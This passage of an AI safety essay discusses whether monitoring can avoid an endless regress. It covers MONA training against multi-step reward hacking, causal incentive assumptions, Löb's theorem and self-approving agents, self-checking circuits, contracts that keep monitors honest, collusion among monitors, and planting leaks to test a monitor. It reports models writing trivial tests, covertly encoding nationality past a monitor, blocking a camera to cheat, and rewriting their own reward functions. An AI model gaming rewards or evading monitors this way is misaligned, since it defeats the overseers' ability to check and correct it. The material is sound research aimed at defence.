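According to Farquhar and colleagues, these designs also depend on stability, an assumption nobody had previously acknowledged. A frozen preference model removes the reason to manipulate readers but does not prevent accidental changes to their opinions.

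### MONA and plans that take several steps

An action can also raise the score by preparing the ground for a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

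apart from any discount on later rewards. MONA maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its actual consequences. Using the same diagrams, they prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Suppose thorough and trivial tests each earn 0.9, and the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training counts both rewards when it trains the first step, so trivial tests lead by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA counts only the first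 reward at that step, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour trivial tests. In the experiment, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, the excluded variable was the applicant's nationality. The model had to rewrite a loan application without it, then approve or reject the application using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A frozen monitor penalised any discussion of nationality in the rewritten text.

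After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, as in the paired runs described earlier for chains of thought, the model's performance fell sharply. It had praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of a Welsh applicant with almost no spare income, but for an otherwise identical English applicant it cited "very little disposable income". The MONA model's results hardly changed with nationality, and it achieved about the best score possible without using nationality.

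This is not clear evidence that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still encoded it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment was a small grid game in which an agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. Each box earns 1 and each step loses 0.01. Because the game lasts at most 50 steps, cheating earns at least 1.5, while honest play earns less than 1. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA.

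MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a frozen model got using the rewritten application. The model in training soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision. Even a prediction market could cause this problem, because traders who noticed the hidden clue would predict a high reward. Approval should therefore depend on whether the overseer can see why an action is useful, not on its outcome.

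Perfect approval is rarely available outside a game. Heath tried approval from classifiers trained to tell intended behaviour from hacked behaviour. The best run with a calibrated classifier produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so the agents may have avoided cheating because they had not learned to do much.

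MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can also gain reward by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA may also rule out useful plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a blunder to experts. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because of this limitation.

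### Other uses in language models

Using separate models for reasoning and answers, together with reward targeting, also removes one path by which a penalty can affect the reasoning. *DeepInnovator*, a system for training language models to do research, uses one model to comment on a draft and a different model to reward the revision. *DeepInnovator* (2026) claims that this blocks common forms of reward hacking, because the comments aren't used to compute the reward.

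A draft can affect the reward through comments that the reward code never reads. The draft affects the comments, the comments affect the revision, and the revision affects the reward. If training credits the first draft with the revision's reward, the agent may have an incentive to write drafts that attract useful comments. This may be harmless. However, keeping the comments out of the reward code doesn't remove this incentive, and it doesn't correct the reward model's own weaknesses.

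*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses causal paths to reward coherent reasoning. It estimates how strongly earlier text directly influences later text by subtracting the influence that passes through the text in between. The result is added to the reward as a measure of coherence. This may improve reasoning, but designers can no longer treat the measure as independent evidence that the reasoning is coherent.

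### What do these guarantees assume?

Each guarantee rests on assumptions, and the regress ends only if somebody can check them without a permanent monitor.

| Assumption | Is one check enough? |
|---|---|
| The diagram is correct | For the software, until it changes; for the outside world, no |
| The code matches the diagram | Yes, until it changes |
| The agent behaves as if it were close to optimal | No |
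| Designers can estimate the effects they need | Only for a fixed simulator or dataset |
| Side effects on the delicate state are harmless | No |

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists standard templates, prior knowledge, and algorithms that learn the structure as sources for a diagram. In practice the agent must rely on the assumptions in whatever diagram it gets. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise describes incentive analysis as relative to a given graph. Everitt and colleagues point out that many arrows follow from the designers' choices, such as what the reward depends on, and engineers can check these by reading the code. They can't learn from the code how an article affects someone's beliefs.

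Routine maintenance can also restore a path from a program's posts to its reward. Suppose a company retrains its preference model every month on recent clicks. The program's posts change readers' opinions, the opinions change the clicks, and the clicks change the model that supplies next month's reward. The incentive to influence readers may return even though nobody has changed the reward code. Reviewing each update could prevent this without a standing monitor, if the reviewers check the training data as well as the code.

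Programming mistakes are easier to check for. Heath's code includes a test that each reward stays attached to the step that earned it, and a proof like the one for seL4 could give stronger assurance for a small component. The reversed penalty in the loan experiment shows that even researchers who study safe objectives need such checks.

The assumption about the agent is harder to check because a control incentive is a fact about optimal policies. A language model may instead follow habits from earlier training. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites a definition under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimises some objective predicts its behaviour well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models learned to exploit a series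 of increasingly flawed tasks. Some then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time in new settings, but further training did not eliminate it. The review cautions that the training was artificial.

Developers can investigate this assumption by changing whether an action is useful and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes such a comparison. The agent has permission to take a certain action in both versions of a task, but the action helps in only one. If the agent takes it equally often in both, something other than its usefulness probably explains the behaviour, and removing the incentive may not stop it. Developers would need to repeat the test for each new model.

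Estimating path-specific effects is difficult even with unlimited experiments. In the news service, whether a user returns affects later clicks directly, and this effect should count towards the score. It also affects later clicks indirectly, by changing which articles the user sees and hence their preferences, and this effect should not count. To separate the two effects exactly, designers would need to observe the same user both returning and staying away. A simulator can calculate both outcomes, but a real service needs further assumptions or approximations.

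Preference data can also mislead when users' aims influence both what they ask and which answers they prefer, a case considered in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). If everyone who asks a certain kind of question has the same aim, the data can't show how someone with a different aim would rate the answers. A preference model or an approval model trained on such data may give bad scores. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of the natural course removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. Under that condition, the system gains nothing by changing its readers' opinions, even if it serves them badly.

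A state's stability has to be checked continually, because no set of examples can prove that it is stable under every kind of ordinary behaviour, though a single example can prove that it is unstable. For example, the articles a reader finds most interesting may also tend to radicalise them. A recommender could then cause radicalisation just by choosing interesting articles, so the company would have to keep measuring readers' opinions.

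### Does the regress end or move?

For deliberate influence on a delicate state, much of the checking moves to the design stage. Somebody has to check the diagram, and a second reviewer can check the first one's work. This series of checks can be short because a diagram may have only a few dozen arrows and stays the same until the design changes. But a missing arrow is more dangerous than a random fault, because training tends to produce a system that uses any available route to a higher score. Reviewers should therefore also test the trained system, as the researchers did when they changed the nationality on loan applications.

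The company still needs a monitor for accidental changes in readers' opinions, and that monitor can fail too. But if the path is really cut, training no longer rewards the recommender for evading the monitor, so it doesn't push up the monitor's miss rate. That rate may still change as readers and articles change. The company can then use the arithmetic for accidental failures to decide how many further checks to add.

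This advantage lasts only while the monitor's readings stay out of the objective. Using those readings to choose between recommenders would be a leak through selection, and would add an arrow in the diagram from the measurement to the selection score.

MONA's overseer needs closer monitoring because the agent still has an incentive to influence approval at every step. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) criticises one-off repairs to reward models because they leave exploitation during later training unmonitored. The same objection applies to an approval model that developers test once and then use throughout training. MONA removes the incentive for plans that depend on later rewards, but developers still have to check whether the overseer approves the right actions.

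## Can checkers check themselves or one another?

The audit-regress argument would fail if the last monitor could check itself, or if two monitors could check each other. Premise 4 rules out both. Logicians have proved a similar result about formal systems that reason about their own proofs. But engineers have known since the late 1960s how to design circuits that signal their own faults, and economists have designed contracts that keep a monitor honest without a second monitor.

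### What can a system prove about itself?

Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them) that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, and a simple code turns strings into numbers, so T can express statements about what T proves. □P means "T proves P", and ⊥ stands for a plainly false statement such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, written ¬□⊥.

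Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if T is consistent, T cannot prove ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. If T could establish its own soundness, it would prove this formula for every P. By Löb's theorem, T proves the formula only when it also proves P. If T proved it for 0 = 1, T would therefore prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem is the special case where P is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

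The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L, constructed by Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent. It proves □L as well, because it can verify any particular proof. Together these give P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □L → P.
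3. That formula is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T therefore proves □L, and by step 2 it proves P.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. A stronger system can prove the first one consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency, so the series of systems is endless, much like the series of monitors. People can still check a particular proof, such as the one for seL4, because it has a finite number of steps.

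The same obstacle affects a program that has to approve its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which repeat like tiles. Suppose an agent takes an action b only if it has proved in T that b will achieve its goal, G. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to approve the rule in general. It knows that the successor will have a proof of b → G before doing b. To conclude that b really will achieve G, it needs

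□(b → G) → (b → G)

for actions it cannot yet list. By Löb's theorem, T does not supply this. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system, which the agent can prove sound. If it starts ten levels up, it can approve ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but they consider the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

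Another approach is to stop requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but they sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

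A company can rely on a firewall monitor that catches 90% of leaks without proving that the monitor is sound. Löb's theorem limits what a monitor can prove about its own reasoning, but it doesn't prevent a monitor from signaling that it has broken down.

### How can a circuit report its own faults?

A broken checker is dangerous because it may look like one that has found nothing wrong. Suppose a checker has one output wire, with 0 for "all well" and 1 for "error". If the wire sticks at 0, the checker can no longer signal an error, and nobody will notice because a working checker also shows 0 nearly all the time.

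Carter and Schneider published a remedy in 1968, and Tamir and Sequin based their own design on it in *Design and Application of Self-Testing Comparators Implemented with MOS PLA's* (1984). The checker has two output wires. The outputs 01 and 10 mean "no error", and a working checker switches between them as its inputs change. The outputs 00 and 11 mean "error". If either wire sticks, the output becomes 00 or 11 as soon as that wire should change.

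For example, suppose two computers do the same calculation, and each produces two bits. An inverter swaps 0 and 1 in the second computer's results. If the computers agree, their first bits form a pair (a, a′) that is either 01 or 10, and so do their second bits, (b, b′). A circuit in Breuer and Carlan (1982), *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, combines the pairs as follows:

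z₁ = (a AND b) OR (a′ AND b′)

z₂ = (a AND b′) OR (a′ AND b).

The table shows the output, z₁z₂, when the circuit works and when the gate that computes "a AND b" is stuck.

| a a′ | b b′ | Do the computers agree? | Working | Gate stuck at 0 | Gate stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | Yes | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 01 | 10 | Yes | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
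| 11 | 10 | No | 11 | 01 | 11 |
| 00 | 10 | No | 00 | 00 | 10 |

While the computers agree, a stuck gate either leaves the output correct or produces an error signal. It never turns 01 into 10 or the reverse. Smith and Metze (1975), in *General Design Rules for the Construction of m-out-of-n Totally Self-Checking Checkers*, define the three properties that such a circuit needs:

- It is self-testing if each fault on a stated list produces an error signal for at least one valid input.
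- It is fault-secure if no fault on the list turns the correct output for a valid input into the other valid output.
- It is code-disjoint if, when it has no faults, every invalid input produces an error signal.

The two-wire circuit has all three properties for a list of faults that includes every case of a single wire stuck at 0 or 1. Anderson and Metze (1973) designed checkers of this type for other codes in *Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes*. They point out that such a checker needs no periodic testing to confirm that it can still detect errors, because ordinary use tests it.

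But ordinary use reveals a fault only if it includes the right inputs. Itoh and Nakamichi note that a module with two pairs of inputs needs four test patterns to reveal every fault. In the table, only the first row exposes the gate stuck at 0, and the same fault in each of the other three gates would show up only in a different row. If all four patterns are equally common, the chance that a particular one doesn't appear in 20 inputs is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%. If a pattern occurs once in a million calculations, the fault it reveals will stay hidden for about a million calculations on average.

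The last two rows show that if the computers disagree before anyone has discovered a stuck gate, the checker may give a valid output and hide the disagreement. Balasubramanian and Prasad (2010) identify this weakness in the conventional circuit. Tamir and Sequin explicitly assume that faults occur one at a time, with enough time between them for normal inputs to expose the first.

The list of faults also leaves out some common defects. A break in a wire can produce a voltage that some gates read as 0 and others as 1. In some circuits, a break can make the output depend on the previous input, and Tamir and Sequin warn that such a fault may escape even a test of every possible input. They therefore drew up a longer list of defects and added rules for placing wires on the chip.

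The checker also cannot detect an error that both computers make. Tamir and Sequin believed that giving the computers different designs would virtually eliminate identical failures, but the 27 missile programs soon cast doubt on this, at least for software.

Something also has to read the two wires and stop the machine. Breuer and Carlan call the unprotected parts of a system its "hardcore". They say designers can make it as small as they like but can never remove it.

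A monitor that searches graders' inputs for chains of thought has the same problem as the checker with one wire, because it nearly always reports finding nothing. Engineers could add one known leak to every batch it searches, so that it would normally report one leak. A report of none would mean that either the monitor or the program that plants the leaks had failed, and a report of two would mean a real leak or a false alarm. The monitor should identify each leak instead of just counting them, because it would also report one if it missed the planted leak and found a real one.

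### Can a contract keep a monitor honest?

Monitors may also fail because they would rather not do the work. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who monitors the person employed to check that others are working. They proposed making that person the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else and so loses money if the staff are idle. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, replies that an owner who has to pay workers once their effort is verified would prefer not to verify it, because the work is already done and confirming it only costs money. This reply assumes that the workers cannot retaliate later.

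Rahman introduces his own solution with the example of a restaurant. Ann employs Bob to count the money in the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can invent one, but if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

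In the general version, the owner tells a worker to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise, and keeps the instruction secret from the monitor. The monitor earns 1/μ for correctly reporting work, 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. Checking takes effort equivalent to losing 1. If μ = 0.9, the payments for correct reports are about 1.11 for work and 10 for shirking.

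| What the monitor does | Expected pay | Value of rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rests and reports work | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rests and reports shirking | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under this contract, the monitor is indifferent between checking and resting, so it has no positive reason to do honest work instead of guessing. Raising both payments by 10% would give it one, because checking would then be worth 2.2 and resting 2.1.

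The owner can plant faults rarely, but must then pay more for each one caught. The payment is 100 if the owner plants a fault once in 100 times, and 1,000 if once in 1,000 times. Rahman acknowledges that real budgets may not be large enough for this. The owner also loses the work the worker would otherwise have done. Rahman suggests avoiding this loss by using a harmless signal instead, such as asking the worker to change the colour of his socks.

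Many organisations already use planted tests. Rahman's examples include American airport security, which adds pictures of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens, and police departments that have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks such as judging the quality of images, includes some images whose quality is known.

Rahman also addresses the regress directly. A monitor might take a shortcut instead of checking properly. If the shortcut can change the pattern of reports, the owner can arrange tests that reveal the change and payments that discourage the shortcut. If the pattern stays the same whatever the workers do, the shortcut detects misconduct as well as proper checking does, so nobody needs to prevent it. The monitor might then replace that shortcut with an even easier one, but it has finitely many options,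 so this has to end. The owner therefore doesn't need a second monitor.

This answer works only if the owner can plant convincing examples of every kind of misconduct that matters. An airport inspector might learn to recognise the superimposed bombs by some flaw in the pictures. The inspector would then pass every test of this type and still miss real bombs. Only a different test, such as smuggling in a weapon, would reveal the problem.

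The contract also fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction. The monitor can then rest and still collect every payment, for a total of 3 instead of 2, and the worker can rest too. Rahman replies that keeping the secret remains one of the stable outcomes, but he accepts that the contract does not withstand collusion.

### What if monitors can bribe one another?

Hurwicz proposed a loop of three monitors in his 2007 Nobel lecture. According to Strulovici's *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), B monitors A, C monitors how B monitors A, and A monitors how C monitors B, so no fourth person is needed. Strulovici thinks the loop is vulnerable to collusion, partly because each member has some indirect control over their own monitor. For example, if B catches A stealing, A could offer C a favourable report in return for discrediting B.

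Strulovici then considers a chain with a new monitor at each level. The first monitor can investigate a suspect at a cost of c. If the suspect is guilty, the investigation finds proof with probability λ. The monitor can also accuse the suspect without proof. After any accusation, the next monitor can investigate whether the accuser had proof, and so on. The process ends when a monitor makes no accusation. Monitor n earns a reward Rₙ for making an accusation and pays a fine Pₙ if the next monitor accuses them. Neighbouring monitors can make private deals.

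Strulovici proves that if monitors care only about money and effort, and if λ is below 1, honest investigation free of collusion is impossible under any upper limit on rewards. For honest investigation to continue along the chain, three conditions have to hold:

1. Bribes must not pay. A monitor who catches the previous one can sell silence for as much as the fine, so the reward for reporting must be at least as large: Rₙ₊₁ ≥ Pₙ.
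2. Blind accusations must not pay. Let β be the chance that the next monitor investigates honestly, and δ the chance that the next monitor makes an accusation regardless. The reward cannot exceed the expected fine: Rₙ ≤ (λβ + δ)Pₙ.
3. Skipping the investigation must be risky. It saves c, so there must be enough honest checking at the next level to offset that saving: β ≥ c/Pₙ.

The first two conditions imply that Rₙ ≤ (λβ + δ)Rₙ₊₁. Since β and δ cannot add up to more than 1, λβ + δ is at most 1 − (1 − λ)β. Now suppose that no reward can exceed some limit, R̄. By the first condition no fine can exceed it either, so β is at least c/R̄. Therefore

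Rₙ₊₁ ≥ G × Rₙ, where G = 1/(1 − (1 − λ)c/R̄).

If λ is below 1, the growth factor G is above 1. Each reward must be at least G times the one before, so the rewards eventually exceed the limit R̄, which is a contradiction. For example, if c = 1, λ = 0.5 and R̄ = 10, then G is about 1.053. Rewards must be at least c, and a reward of 1 growing by this factor passes 10 after 45 rounds. With R̄ = 100, passing the limit takes 919 rounds.

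The chain of monitors fails even though few disputes would involve 45 accusations in a row. If the forty-fifth monitor will not investigate honestly, the forty-fourth has no reason to either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The monitors in this argument are perfectly rational and entirely selfish. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically.

The theorem's contradiction disappears if investigations always find proof, because G then equals 1. Strulovici also sketches a version, closer to how most organisations work, in which a monitor who reports nothing can be investigated too. The result in that version requires λ to be below one half, so it neither rules out honest monitoring by people who catch 90% of misconduct nor shows that such monitoring would succeed.

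Ann's contract avoids the chain because she already knows the right answer on the nights when she took the money, so she can judge Bob's report without investigating. But Bob has to trust her too, since she could avoid paying his wage by lying about what she took. Rahman assumes the secret instructions are verifiable. Ann could meet this assumption by leaving a sealed note of each night's answer with a third person.

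### Planting leaks to test a monitor

A company can test a firewall's monitor in much the same way. Engineers copy a finished episode, insert its chain of thought into the copied grader input, and give that copy to the monitor to see whether it notices the planted leak. The copy must not reach any grader whose score affects training, because that would be a real leak. To test the firewall itself, engineers can use paired runs, which swap the reasoning and compare scores.

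A small number of tests can detect a serious decline. Suppose a monitor used to catch 90% of leaks, and engineers want to know whether it now catches only 60%. They plant 20 leaks and investigate the monitor if it catches fewer than 16. A monitor that still catches 90% has about a 4% chance of being investigated, and one that has declined to 60% has about a 5% chance of passing.

The program that plants the leaks doesn't need a permanent monitor above it. If it stops inserting them, the monitor reports nothing and the engineers investigate. A more serious problem is that it may plant only leaks that are easy to find. If the same engineer wrote both this program and the monitor, they may have assumed in both that reasoning always appears in a field called "reasoning". Somebody else should therefore design some of the tests and include copies of real leaks.

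The economists' results concern monitors that respond to rewards. A fixed text search runs the same way every time, whatever the rewards, so Strulovici's theorem does not apply to it. A person paid to read transcripts may start skimming after 500 that contain nothing unusual. Planting a few unusual transcripts and paying a bonus for finding them could help.

Rahman's payment formula could also serve as the reward for training a monitor. If one grader input in 1,000 contains a leak, a model that always answers "clean" is right 99.9% of the time. Under the formula, a correct "clean" scores about 1.001 and a correct "leak" scores 1,000, so always answering "clean" averages 1, while perfect accuracy averages 2. Machine learning engineers use similar weights when one kind of example is rare. A monitor trained on planted leaks may learn to recognise only the type it was trained on, so engineers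 need to test it on different types of planted leak.

Training could have an effect similar to bribery if it rewarded an AI worker model and its monitor together whenever a task finished without an alarm. A worker model that knew which leaks were planted could also tell the monitor, just as Rahman's worker might reveal the secret instruction. Engineers should therefore hide the schedule of planted leaks from both models.

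Fixed programs can usefully monitor each other, contrary to premise 4. Suppose each of two monitors checks daily that the other is running and that its code is unaltered. If one stops, the other will report it, so a failure goes unnoticed only if both stop at once. But these checks can't confirm that either monitor searches for the right things. The two may also miss the same problems, as separately written programs sometimes do.
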